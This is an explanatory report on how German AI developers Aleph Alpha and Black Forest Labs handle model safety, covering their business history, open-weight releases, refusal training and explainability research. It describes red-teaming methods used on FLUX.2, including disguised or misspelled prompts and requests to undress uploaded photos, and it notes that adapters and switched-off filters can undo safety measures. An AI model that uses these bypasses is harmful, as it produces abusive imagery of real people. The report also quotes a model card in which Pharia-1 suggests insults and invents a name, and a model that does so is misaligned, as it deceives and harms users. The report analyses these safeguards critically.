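# Safety practices and public stances of Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and other German AI developers

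## Which German companies are meant, and what counts as a safety practice?

Many German companies build products on artificial intelligence, but few train the underlying models. Two that do are known internationally. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, makes language models for companies and public authorities. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg and San Francisco, makes models that generate images and video. Both train foundation models, meaning large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most public argument about AI safety concerns those larger labs.

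### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis, a former research and development manager at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, an AI specialist from Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in January 2019. The company's published timeline dates its first major model, Luminous, to April 2022, a data centre in Bavaria with 512 Nvidia A100 chips to September of that year, and a chatbot for the public sector to October. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that the company now develops small language models for enterprises and government agencies and has raised about $126 million in venture funding. Its newest product is Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, whose release dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

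Aleph Alpha's most important outside owner is the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets. Andrulis stepped down as managing director and managers close to Schwarz took over, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. When Schwarz later moved to buy out another investor, Bosch Ventures, Andrulis was still the largest shareholder but no longer held any position in the company, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. In September 2026, Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with the larger Canadian developer Cohere, subject to regulatory approval. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that the deal has closed.

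### Black Forest Labs

Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. They had earlier helped develop Stable Diffusion, a widely used series of open image models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source image generator startup Black Forest Labs raises $300M* (2025). The new company's models are all named FLUX. It launched with FLUX.1 and $31 million in seed funding, and has since raised more than $450 million, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). A round in December 2025 valued it at $3.25 billion. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia.

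Black Forest Labs had a team of 100 in October 2026. It lists its current models as FLUX 3 Image, FLUX 3 Video (which also generates sound), FLUX 3 Action (which predicts movements for robots, simulators and games) and FLUX 3 Image Klein, a smaller image model that people can run on their own hardware. Many people use FLUX without knowing it, since Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on the company's models.

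Black Forest Labs is only partly German. Black Forest Labs (2025) gives Freiburg as its headquarters, but the licensor in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* is a US corporation, Black Forest Labs, Inc., and Delaware law governs the agreement. Even users in Germany who downloaded FLUX.1 [dev] under that licence therefore license it from an American company. The same corporation was the contract party in Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025). Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026), customers in the European Union contract with BFL GmbH in Freiburg instead. These documents do not establish which company owns the other.

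### What "frontier-adjacent" means

Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs can both be called "frontier-adjacent". They train their own models, and they compete in a niche where they do not have to outspend the largest labs, which they could not afford to do. Fortune (2026) put AI venture investment in 2025 at roughly $270 billion, nearly 80% of it in North America. The two companies have together raised roughly $580 million since they were founded, or about 0.2% of that one-year total. Much of the industry's money goes on chips, so the gap in computing power is also wide. Goldman (2026) writes in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* that even Cohere, the larger partner in the planned merger, has struggled to keep pace with US labs that spend billions on talent, chips and data centres.

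The label covers two different positions. Aleph Alpha is behind the frontier, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was no longer trying to outperform models from OpenAI or Meta. Black Forest Labs is close to the front of its own field. *FLUX 3* (2026) reports preliminary comparisons in which the company's video model won 52% of match-ups against Google's Gemini Omni Flash and 77% against Runway Gen-4.5. These are the company's own figures, and 52% is barely better than even, but roughly matching Google is a strong result for a team of 100.

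The difference affects how much safety work to expect. A small developer of language models can argue that any dangerous ability will appear first in a larger lab's model, and that the larger lab will have to deal with it first. That argument has some force for Aleph Alpha but much less for Black Forest Labs, which says its models are the most capable image generators that anyone can download.

### How the models are made

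Developers build both kinds of model in two stages. The first, pre-training, is much more expensive and teaches the model general patterns from a very large body of data. The second, fine-tuning, adjusts the model using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. Over an enormous number of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all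 of these help it predict. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers make it usable by fine-tuning it on questions with good answers, or on pairs of answers that people have ranked. At this stage they can also train it to refuse certain requests.

FLUX.2 [dev] is a text-to-image model with 32 billion parameters, of a type called a rectified flow transformer. It learns from pictures with captions. Training blends an image x with random noise ε to get z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (pure image) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and must predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps against the predicted direction, with the user's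 prompt in place of the caption. In practice x is a compressed code for the image, which saves a lot of computation. Developers can also train a "distilled" version that needs fewer steps and so runs faster on cheap hardware.

Black Forest Labs pre-trained FLUX 3 on images, video and audio together, and the robotics firm mimic then helped fine-tune it for robot tasks with a limited amount of extra data. Fine-tuning can also steer a model away from producing harmful images.

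A developer can remove material from the data before pre-training and suppress unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. Neither method is completely effective. An image model can combine features learned from lawful pictures into an unlawful one, so deleting every unlawful picture from the training data would not be enough to prevent unlawful output.

### Open weights, and why nobody can take them back

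A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the file so that anyone can download and run it. A model published this way is called open-weight, though its licence may still restrict use. Of the five open-weight models in the FLUX.2 family, Black Forest Labs released three for non-commercial use only and two under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that also allows commercial use.

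On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can block a prompt, scan the resulting picture, close an account, or replace the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. FLUX 3 Image Klein can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so the prompt and the picture need never leave the user's computer. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for the most capable of these require people to use the filters, but someone running a model at home can still leave them off.

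Recalling a released model is no easier than monitoring it. The FLUX.1 [dev] licence lets Black Forest Labs end the agreement at any time by giving notice, after which the user must stop using the model. But the company has no technical means of enforcing this. The file keeps working, users can pass copies to others, and the company will often not know who has them. Black Forest Labs concedes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it cannot withdraw every copy of a model if a vulnerability comes to light after release. It can publish a corrected version, but the flawed one stays in circulation. Most of the safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

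Customers often want this loss of control. Goldman explains that open weights let them inspect a model, customise it and run it on their own infrastructure, sometimes fully offline. This suits buyers of sovereign AI, the industry's term for AI whose data, hardware and control stay within a chosen country or organisation. A ministry that runs a model offline does so partly to keep the supplier from reading its files, but this also keeps the supplier from seeing misuse.

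### Terms for the harms and the tests

Two kinds of harmful image often come up with image generators: CSAM and NCII. CSAM is child sexual abuse material, which here includes synthetic images. NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of identifiable people made or shared without their consent. Testers need more concrete criteria. When Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to examine FLUX.2, the people labelling possible NCII considered, among other things, whether the person pictured was in a state of undress and whether they were recognisable.

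Cinder's work was red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. The testers used nearly 4,000 prompts. In some they asked for forbidden content outright, and in others they hid the request in an innocent context or scrambled the spelling. For models that edit pictures, they also uploaded images of clothed people and asked the model to undress them. Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain, since the next attacker may think of something the testers did not.

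An adapter is a small add-on file that changes what a downloaded model produces. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables) needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take little computation to train and are easy to share. Most uses are harmless, such as imitating a drawing style or showing a retailer's product correctly. But an adapter can also enable the model to reproduce a real person's face, or to produce content that the developer had trained it to avoid.

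### Four meanings of "safety"

AI companies use the word "safety" for at least four different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Preventing misuse means making it harder for people to do harm with the model on purpose. Examples include using filters against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and closing the account of anyone who tries to produce it.

A model is reliable for the customer if it does its job correctly when everyone involved means well. A language model that invents a paragraph of tax law is unsafe in this sense. Deutscher reports that Aleph Alpha builds custom tests to check that its models work as expected, and that it has published research on preventing such inventions, known as hallucinations, in systems that answer from a customer's documents.

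Legal compliance covers what the law requires, whether or not the company would have done it anyway. Black Forest Labs has a public page with the training data disclosures that California requires and its documentation under the EU's AI Act. The Act's heaviest requirements apply to models trained with the most computing power.

Preparing for catastrophic risk means planning for harm on a very large scale, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The largest US labs publish policies for this called frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and describe how the developer will test for them and respond.

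Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. A model can answer every question about building permits correctly and still help to write malicious software, and a company can file its paperwork on time without ever having tried to break its own model. Licence wording can also be mistaken for preparation for catastrophe. The FLUX.1 [dev] licence mentions nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in an export-control clause, which binds the user to trade law and involves no test of what the model can do.

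The sections below examine both companies on all four. We would expect their strengths to differ. Aleph Alpha sells to organisations it knows, which will complain if the answers are wrong, so it has a commercial reason to work on reliability and compliance. Black Forest Labs releases some of its models for anyone to download and run on their own hardware, and misuse by strangers is the more pressing problem for those models. Neither company has much commercial reason to prepare for catastrophe.

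## Why did Aleph Alpha turn to enterprise software, and why does it train models again?

Aleph Alpha turned to selling software in 2024 because, by the usual account, trying to become Germany's OpenAI had proved too expensive. Although it is often said to have given up on models then, it kept training them throughout, and in October 2026 it released a new one, Kolibri, that anyone can download.

### Luminous and the 2023 funding round

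In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Aleph Alpha released Luminous, a model that worked with images and text in five languages. Bergen (2024) reports in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* that after ChatGPT, governments and investors suddenly cared about language models. Germany wanted a German developer to support, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious candidate. Andrulis began to meet Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently. In November 2023, he stood beside Economy Minister Robert Habeck to announce that the company, which had about 60 employees, had raised more than $500 million.

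According to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha unveils new AI stack "Pharia AI"*, only €110 million (23%) of the €470 million total was equity, meaning money that investors pay for shares. Another €300 million was research funding for a new subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research, and the last €60 million consisted of orders that backers had committed to place. Bergen adds that the research money was a ten-year grant, or €30 million a year if spread evenly, from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the billionaire behind the Schwarz Group set up. Aleph Alpha confirmed this breakdown only long after the announcement, and it did not disclose a valuation.

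The breakdown matters because a company can spend equity on whatever it thinks will win, including a very large order of chips, while a research grant must be spent on a set purpose and an order brings in nothing until the company has delivered something. A month after Aleph Alpha's announcement, the Paris developer Mistral raised €385 million to build its own language models. By June 2024 investors valued Mistral at $6 billion, and it had released several new models while Luminous went without notable updates. Aleph Alpha probably had no more money than Mistral to spend freely on competing in model development, although it had sounded better funded.

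Sales were also poor. Aleph Alpha projected €5.9 million for 2023 and took in just under €1 million. Andrulis told Sifted (2024) that he had spent the year raising money and regarded it as "almost pre-revenue". That description is reasonable for a young research company but odd given the sales Aleph Alpha had projected.

### PhariaAI

In late August 2024 Aleph Alpha announced a new strategy built around PhariaAI, which it described as an operating system for generative AI. That description is a slight exaggeration, since PhariaAI is a set of programs that a company or public authority uses to build and run its own AI applications, in the cloud or on its own machines.

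The Decoder describes four main parts. Staff who know a subject, such as building permits, use Pharia Catch to record and structure their knowledge. Developers then use Pharia Studio to build an application from that knowledge and a pre-trained model. Pharia OS runs the application, controls who may use it and monitors it. Other employees use Pharia Assistant, a simple interface. The pre-trained model can come from Aleph Alpha or someone else, so the customer can replace it when a better one appears.

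Baden-Württemberg, the company's home state, was an early customer. In July 2024 Aleph Alpha announced that state employees would use the system to manage files, search documents and write emails. One part ran on Aleph Alpha's own model and another on one from Mistral.

Andrulis gave mainly economic reasons for the change. He told Bergen that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own, and cited the cost of competing on computing power and the consolidation of the industry. He told Sifted that Google and Microsoft did not need to earn a return on their models, because they used them to strengthen products they already sold. A startup that had to earn its money back could not compete with them on price. *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft* (Hersey, 2024) reports that he also complained that the big companies' model-building absorbed much of the world's talent.

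People close to the company gave Bergen a less flattering account, blaming slow decisions and the strain of being a national champion. Around the time of the 2023 round, the leadership was arguing over whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad and accept Intel as an investor. The company turned Intel down, and Andrulis said he preferred a deal that did not oblige it to buy computing from its investors. That choice was principled but may have hurt the company. Thomas Odenwald, who was a vice president at Aleph Alpha for four months, partly blamed German customers, whom he saw as risk-averse and slow to decide.

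Andrulis was too pessimistic about whether a European model developer could keep raising money. He warned that companies like Mistral could end up owing their investors a billion euros or dollars in liquidation preferences (the right to get their money back first if the company is sold) before finding a way to make money. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). The valuation doesn't show that Mistral is profitable, so he may still be right about the business model.

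### The model work that continued

Bergen's original report on the 2024 change said that Aleph Alpha still planned to develop models, but that they would no longer be the centre of its commercial strategy. The Decoder reported the change as a move away from developing large language models, and this became the common account. On the day it launched PhariaAI, the company released two new models, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control and a variant with further training for sensitive topics. Both are small, with 7 billion parameters each. Aleph Alpha published them with the complete training code, for non-commercial research and education.

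The research group then worked on models without a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary that suits English often splits German words into many small fragments. Aleph Alpha presented its tokenizer-free design as the basis for the next generation of Pharia models, in a collaboration with the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division. It released a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, TFree-HAT 7B. The company is also a partner in a European project to build open-source language models, according to OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

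For two years Aleph Alpha sold software and did research on small models, but it never gave up training models. The most likely reason is the ten-year research grant, because it paid for work that PhariaAI's customers had not asked for.

### Schwarz Group and the departure of Andrulis

The Schwarz Group invested in Aleph Alpha, funded its research and gave it a sales channel. It held around 20% of Aleph Alpha through Schwarz Digits, which also runs the cloud service STACKIT. Aleph Alpha began selling PhariaAI as a service on STACKIT.

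Schwarz's influence over management came later. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive in August 2025. By October Andrulis had to give up the post, and the company offered him a seat on its advisory board. Ilhan Scheer, until then chief growth officer, became the second co-chief executive. In early 2026 the company cut around 50 jobs, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I'm out." NZZ reported that he had been pushed out, but he would not comment on Schwarz's influence. He soon announced a new AI startup with the consulting firm Roland Berger.

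### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced a plan to combine. The plan built on the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany had launched in February to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Germany's digital ministry now plans to be an anchor customer for the combined company and to give sovereign AI priority in public procurement. The Decoder's source said that Aleph Alpha's existing contracts with that ministry and with Baden-Württemberg were a major draw for Cohere.

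The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The new company will keep the name Cohere and employ more than 1,000 people. It will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Scheer will be chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach will be chief research officer. Both companies call the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told BetaKit, the Canadian outlet that published Riehl's report, that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha.

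The terms support that reading, since Aleph Alpha's shareholders will exchange their shares for Cohere's. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that they will get one Cohere share for every nine they hold. Their stake in the combined company also depends on how many shares each company has issued. The combined company's reported value of about $20 billion is generous. Deutscher reports that Cohere was valued at $7 billion a year before the signing and had revenue of $240 million in 2025, so investors would be paying more than 80 times Cohere's annual revenue.

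Schwarz has committed €500 million to lead Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this "structured financing", which can include loans and other arrangements as well as shares. After Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round, it seems wise not to count the whole sum as equity until the terms are known. Cohere's systems will also run on STACKIT, so some of the money may return to Schwarz as hosting fees.

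When it announced the signed agreement, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty concerns who is in control. Safeguards of that kind might stop a foreign owner or government from cutting off a German ministry, but they may have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), sovereignty has no settled definition, so companies and governments can claim progress on it while avoiding its harder demands. German buyers who chose Aleph Alpha because it was German will soon have a supplier under a Canadian name.

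The companies expected to complete the deal before the end of 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that regulators had approved it.

### Kolibri

Aleph Alpha released Kolibri on 3 October 2026, seventeen days after signing the agreement. Kumar (2026) reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* that the company trained the model from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, rather than giving an American or Chinese model extra German training. The weights are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence.

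TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of Kolibri's design. The model has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion for each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. Kolibri is a "mixture of experts", with 384 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to six. The output is a weighted sum over those six, Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the token's representation x and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. Each token uses 4.4% of the parameters, although it goes to only 1.6% of the experts, because it also passes through parts of the model that all tokens share.

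Kolibri therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 3.5 billion parameters, but all 78.1 billion of its parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, that takes 78 gigabytes. An agency can run it on a good server, but not on an ordinary office computer.

Kolibri also saves computation on long documents. Language models use a step called attention to relate each token to earlier ones, and this step takes more computation as the text gets longer. In 40 of Kolibri's 50 layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, while in the other ten it covers the whole text. At the maximum length the company supports, about a million tokens, each new token therefore requires roughly 10.5 million comparisons instead of 52 million. Aleph Alpha trained the model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so the maximum is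 about four times as long as the longest text in its training.

German makes up 21.3% of Kolibri's pre-training data, or more than 4 trillion of the first 20 trillion tokens. Kolibri uses a tokenizer with 128,000 entries, designed to keep German compound words intact. The company evidently decided against using its tokenizer-free method for its main product, at least this time. It also built tests for public administration and for the car, semiconductor, aerospace and industrial technology sectors, which suggests that it hopes to find customers there.

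In Aleph Alpha's own tests, Kolibri scored 96.9 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 85.9 on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Its overall score was 75.5 in English and 70.8 in German, so even a model built for German does better in English, if the two sets of tests are equally hard. The company claims that Kolibri can match models with up to four times as many active parameters on several kinds of task. In *Kolibri* (2026), LeMagIT judged that the model was not the best open-weight reasoning model available, and that its advantages were its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency. This is a more modest and much more realistic ambition than the one Aleph Alpha had in 2023.

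A large part of Aleph Alpha seems to have worked on Kolibri. The linguistics paper *I play of the cello* (2026) cites the model's technical report and credits it to the company and 66 other authors. Aleph Alpha had roughly 200 employees in September 2024 and later cut about 50 jobs.

### Which explanation fits?

Cost is enough to explain why Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with OpenAI, but not why a company would stop training models altogether, since a model like Kolibri can be trained for far less. The first and longest stage of Kolibri's training took 768 Nvidia B200 chips 21 days, or about 387,000 chip-hours. If renting a chip cost $4 an hour (an assumption, since the company has not published a price), that stage cost about $1.5 million. The full bill was higher because it includes later training stages, failed experiments, an earlier model called Kolibri Origin and salaries. Even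 so, it was far less than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" in chips that Andrulis had told Sifted made no economic sense.

Revenue better explains the timing of the turn. Aleph Alpha had missed its 2023 revenue target by more than 80% and then told investors it would reach €20 million in 2024, so it needed a product that organisations would sign long contracts for. PhariaAI seems to have worked at first. By September 2024 the company had 30 to 40 customers and, according to Bergen's sources, annual recurring revenue of about €20 million. This was roughly half a million euros or more per customer, far more than most organisations would pay for access to a model that was already falling behind.

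Customers gave Aleph Alpha reasons both to train its own models and to concentrate on software. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aleph Alpha Bets on Curated Models to Rival OpenAI* describes an interview in which Andrulis spoke of strong demand from finance, manufacturing and security companies and argued that they needed more specialised models than the ones behind popular chatbots. Yet Baden-Württemberg was content to run part of its system on a French model. Public buyers evidently wanted control over their data and a supplier they could trust, but at least some did not require a German-made model.

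Schwarz's managers arrived a year after Aleph Alpha's 2024 turn to enterprise software, so Schwarz is a poor explanation for that decision. Its influence better explains the later return to training models, because Schwarz wants organisations to rent space on STACKIT, and a capable German model that runs there gives them a reason to do so. It is not publicly known whether Schwarz asked for Kolibri. The simplest account is that the Schwarz foundation's grant kept a research team together through the software years, and that efficient designs like the mixture of experts then made it affordable to turn the research into a product.

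It is less clear how long the product will last. Cohere has its own family of language models, Command, and the combined company may not want to maintain two.

### How the turn changed the risks

With PhariaAI, Aleph Alpha gained control over how models are used, because the software can restrict who uses an application and record what they do. But the company gave up some control over the models themselves. When the model comes from Mistral, Aleph Alpha had no part in choosing the training data or deciding what the model should refuse. Much of the responsibility also passes to the customer, who may run everything on its own machines. The likely harms resemble those of ordinary office software but have more serious consequences. For example, a letter to a citizen might cite an invented rule, or the wrong employee might be able to search a confidential file. Aleph Alpha does at least know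 who its customers are and has contracts with them.

Kolibri reverses much of this. Aleph Alpha chose the data and trained the model, including to withhold an answer when evidence is missing, so it is responsible for how the model behaves at release. It can't control who uses the model after that. Access to the company's models has become steadily easier. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, found plenty of documentation for Luminous but could not locate the model. Pharia-1 was public but closed to commercial users. Anyone can download Kolibri, retrain it and build it into a product, so misuse by strangers is now a problem for Aleph Alpha as well as for Black Forest Labs. Kolibri can also call other software tools, so it may act on a mistake, for example by changing a record, before anyone has read its output.

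The best reason not to worry too much about Kolibri's release is that stronger open models are already free to use, so it probably adds little to the help a malicious person can get with, for example, a cyberattack. That reasoning depends on the company staying behind the frontier. It will be harder to rely on after the merger, because Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says he is building a champion "at the frontier". Cohere's safety framework would then govern how the company's models are tested and released.

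## What safety measures does Aleph Alpha build into its models?

Most of Aleph Alpha's safety work on its downloadable models concerns reliability, which is what ministries and manufacturers pay for. The company built AtMan, a tool that shows which parts of a text led to an answer, and trained Kolibri to withhold an answer when the evidence is missing. It has done less to prevent misuse. In 2024 it trained one of the two versions of Pharia-1 to reject harmful requests and marketed the other as free of "shutdown behavior". No framework that Cohere applies after the merger will change the models people have already downloaded.

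### AtMan: tracing an answer to its source

An official who asks a language model about a contract will want to know which clause the answer came from. Aleph Alpha recognized this need early, and its press release *Breaking Boundaries* (2023) advertised new versions of Luminous on their explainability. The company's best-documented work on the problem is AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", which Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues introduced in *AtMan* (2023). All three lead authors worked at Aleph Alpha, and one was its co-founder Samuel Weinbach.

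In the attention step, a language model computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. (A score z becomes e^z, divided by the sum of e^z over all the scores.) The larger a token's share, the more it influences the result. AtMan interferes with these scores as follows:

1. Run the model on the text as normal and record the probability it assigns to the answer.
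2. Choose one token of the input and multiply every attention score that points to it by 0.1, in all layers of the model.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability of the same answer.
4. Restore the scores and repeat with the next token, until every token has had its turn.
5. Rank the tokens by how far the answer's probability fell.

The fall is measured as the change in −log p, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the paper's example, the text is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer is "fries". With nothing suppressed, −log p is 1.72, a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" gives the highest score, 14.2, and lowers the probability of "fries" to less than one in a million, so "burgers" is the word that best explains the answer.

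Suppressing one token at a time fails when several tokens carry the same information. The model receives a picture of a panda as a grid of patches, and if AtMan suppresses only one patch, the others still show a panda. AtMan therefore also suppresses every token whose internal representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the chosen token, in proportion to the similarity.

Multiplying the scores is a slightly crude way to reduce the attention a token gets. A token with a score of zero still gets some attention, since e⁰ is 1, and a token with a negative score would gain attention. Deiseroth and colleagues tried adjusting the scores by addition, but this did slightly worse once they included the similar tokens. Blocking tokens completely also gave worse results.

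The published results are good for text and less impressive for pictures. The text test used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions, each paired with a paragraph in which the answer is marked. On average, 73.7% of AtMan's highlighting fell on the marked words, against 72.7% for the best rival method. The marked words made up about 2% of a typical paragraph, so both methods did far better than chance. For pictures, AtMan scored 65.5% and the best rival 60.5%. But the marked objects filled 56% of the average picture, so a method that highlighted everything equally would have scored about 56%.

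AtMan's main advantage is that it needs little memory, as its lead on text is only one percentage point. The rival methods trace the model's calculations backwards, which can more than double the memory required, while AtMan needs hardly more than an ordinary run. A customer can therefore use it on the same hardware that already runs the model. It takes longer, because a text of 1,024 tokens requires 1,024 extra runs, but these can happen in parallel, and suppressing whole phrases or sentences at once reduces their number. The researchers tried this on an employment contract of around 500 tokens, with questions about details such as the hourly pay, and AtMan highlighted the right passages.

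These tests measure whether AtMan highlights what a person would highlight. That is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for what the model relied on, and the two may diverge further as models grow. On images, AtMan's score fell from 65.5% with a 6-billion-parameter model to 63.6% with a 30-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more complex explanations, and they do not expect these to agree better with human ones.

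AtMan also covers only the input. If a model answers from something it learned in training, no clause in the contract is the source, but AtMan will still rank one highest. If the contract contains an error, AtMan will highlight it as readily as a correct clause. It helps only people who use it to check answers carefully. Aleph Alpha recommends explainability checks as a way for customers to create an audit trail. It continues to work on explainability with the Technical University of Darmstadt in a joint group called Lab 1141.

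### Pharia-1, with and without refusals

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. Aleph Alpha released Pharia-1 in two versions, and only "control-aligned" received that training. The company advertised the other version, "control", as suitable for critical applications "without the risk of shutdown behavior". It did not define the phrase, but it probably means that the model will not refuse partway through a task.

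Treating refusal as a defect makes some sense for Aleph Alpha's customers. Suppose a police force uses a model to summarise witness statements, and the model refuses to summarise one because it describes an assault. If an automated process needs that summary, the process stops, which for its users is no different from a crash. The police have a legitimate reason to handle violent text, but the model cannot verify this. On this view, the customer should decide what the system rejects.

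The argument's weakness is that someone still has to do the rejecting. A large company may build its own filters, but a small office may assume the model includes them. Aleph Alpha also released the weights of both versions for research and education on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who download "control" there may not have any filters of their own.

Both versions began with the same pre-trained model. To reduce harmful content and personal information in its data, Aleph Alpha removed 4.58 million popular websites, including pornographic sites, social networks and forums. Its other filters were mostly based on form, such as the length of a document or its share of capital letters, so a well-written extremist essay on an obscure website could have passed every filter.

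According to *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM*, Aleph Alpha trained the "control" version to follow users' instructions by fine-tuning the model on about 640,000 examples of instructions and good responses, and then on 3,200 harder ones in English. It made the "control-aligned" version by training "control" further with KTO, a method that uses answers labelled as good or bad and makes the good ones more likely. For the safety part, the good examples were safe responses to dangerous prompts, and the bad examples were unsafe responses that "control" had produced. The company's model card instead names DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers. One of the two documents must be wrong, though the practical difference is small.

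Aleph Alpha reports in the model card how often each version gave an unsafe answer to prompts designed to elicit one. The company classes an answer as unsafe if it is harmful, likely to offend, or helpful to someone who wants to do harm, and as deceitful if it lies, invents information or falsely claims abilities such as making phone calls. It used another developer's language model and human experts as judges, and did not tell the experts which model had written each answer.

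| Model | Unsafe answers | Deceitful answers | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 5.1% | 0.4% | 4.30 |
| Pharia-1 control-aligned | 8.9% | 1.3% | 4.14 |
| Pharia-1 control | 35.0% | 5.1% | 3.27 |

Safety training removed about three quarters of the unsafe answers, but "control-aligned" still gave nearly three times as many as Meta's model of similar size. Aleph Alpha understates this gap when it describes its model as following "closely" behind, though the company deserves credit for publishing a comparison that it lost. The model card does not give the number of prompts. It also doesn't describe any systematic attempt to get around the safety training with disguised requests, so the rate of unsafe answers under attack could be much higher.

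Aleph Alpha found that KTO made answers wordier and more generic, which is part of the case for leaving "control" without it. When a prompt asked for a particular length, "control" missed it by 70% on average and "control-aligned" by 139%, a problem for a customer who needs three-line summaries. Other measures show little clear harm. "Control-aligned" followed all the instructions in a general prompt slightly more often (56.8% against 52.7%), but did slightly worse on engineering prompts.

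The company blamed the wordiness on synthetic training data and on automated judges that prefer long answers. If that is right, the safety examples were not the cause. But they were part of the same training step, so customers who wanted short answers had to give up the refusals too. A third version, trained on the safety examples without the rest of the preference training, might have kept the refusals without the long answers, but Aleph Alpha does not mention trying this in its documents.

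Aleph Alpha recommended the "control-aligned" version for chat, but the model card still includes a warning about harmful language. It illustrates this with a sample exchange in which someone asks how best to insult a neighbour, and the model suggests mocking the neighbour's appearance and possessions.

Pharia-1's model card contains no tests of dangerous capabilities. It forbids using the models for terrorism, malicious code or nuclear applications, but does not report whether they could help with those things. This omission was defensible in 2024, given the models' low scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. "Control" solved 1.4% and "control-aligned" 16.3%, while Meta's model solved 57.3%. Aleph Alpha makes the fair objection that it did not tailor its models to such benchmarks, but models with those scores were unlikely to be the best tool available to someone trying to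 build a weapon.

### Withholding an answer when the evidence is missing

The Pharia-1 card also includes a bad answer to a harmless question. Asked for the name of "our new Software engineer", the model answers John Doe, although it has no information about the engineer and should have said so. For an administration, this may be the more common danger, because an invented name or fee looks just like a real one.

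Aleph Alpha used a method known as Merlin-Arthur to train Kolibri to withhold an answer in such cases. Heidelberg University's *Scaling the Right Things*, the abstract of a talk on trustworthy language models, presents a version of the method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model should answer from the passages, but it may ignore them and guess, or rely on one that only sounds relevant.

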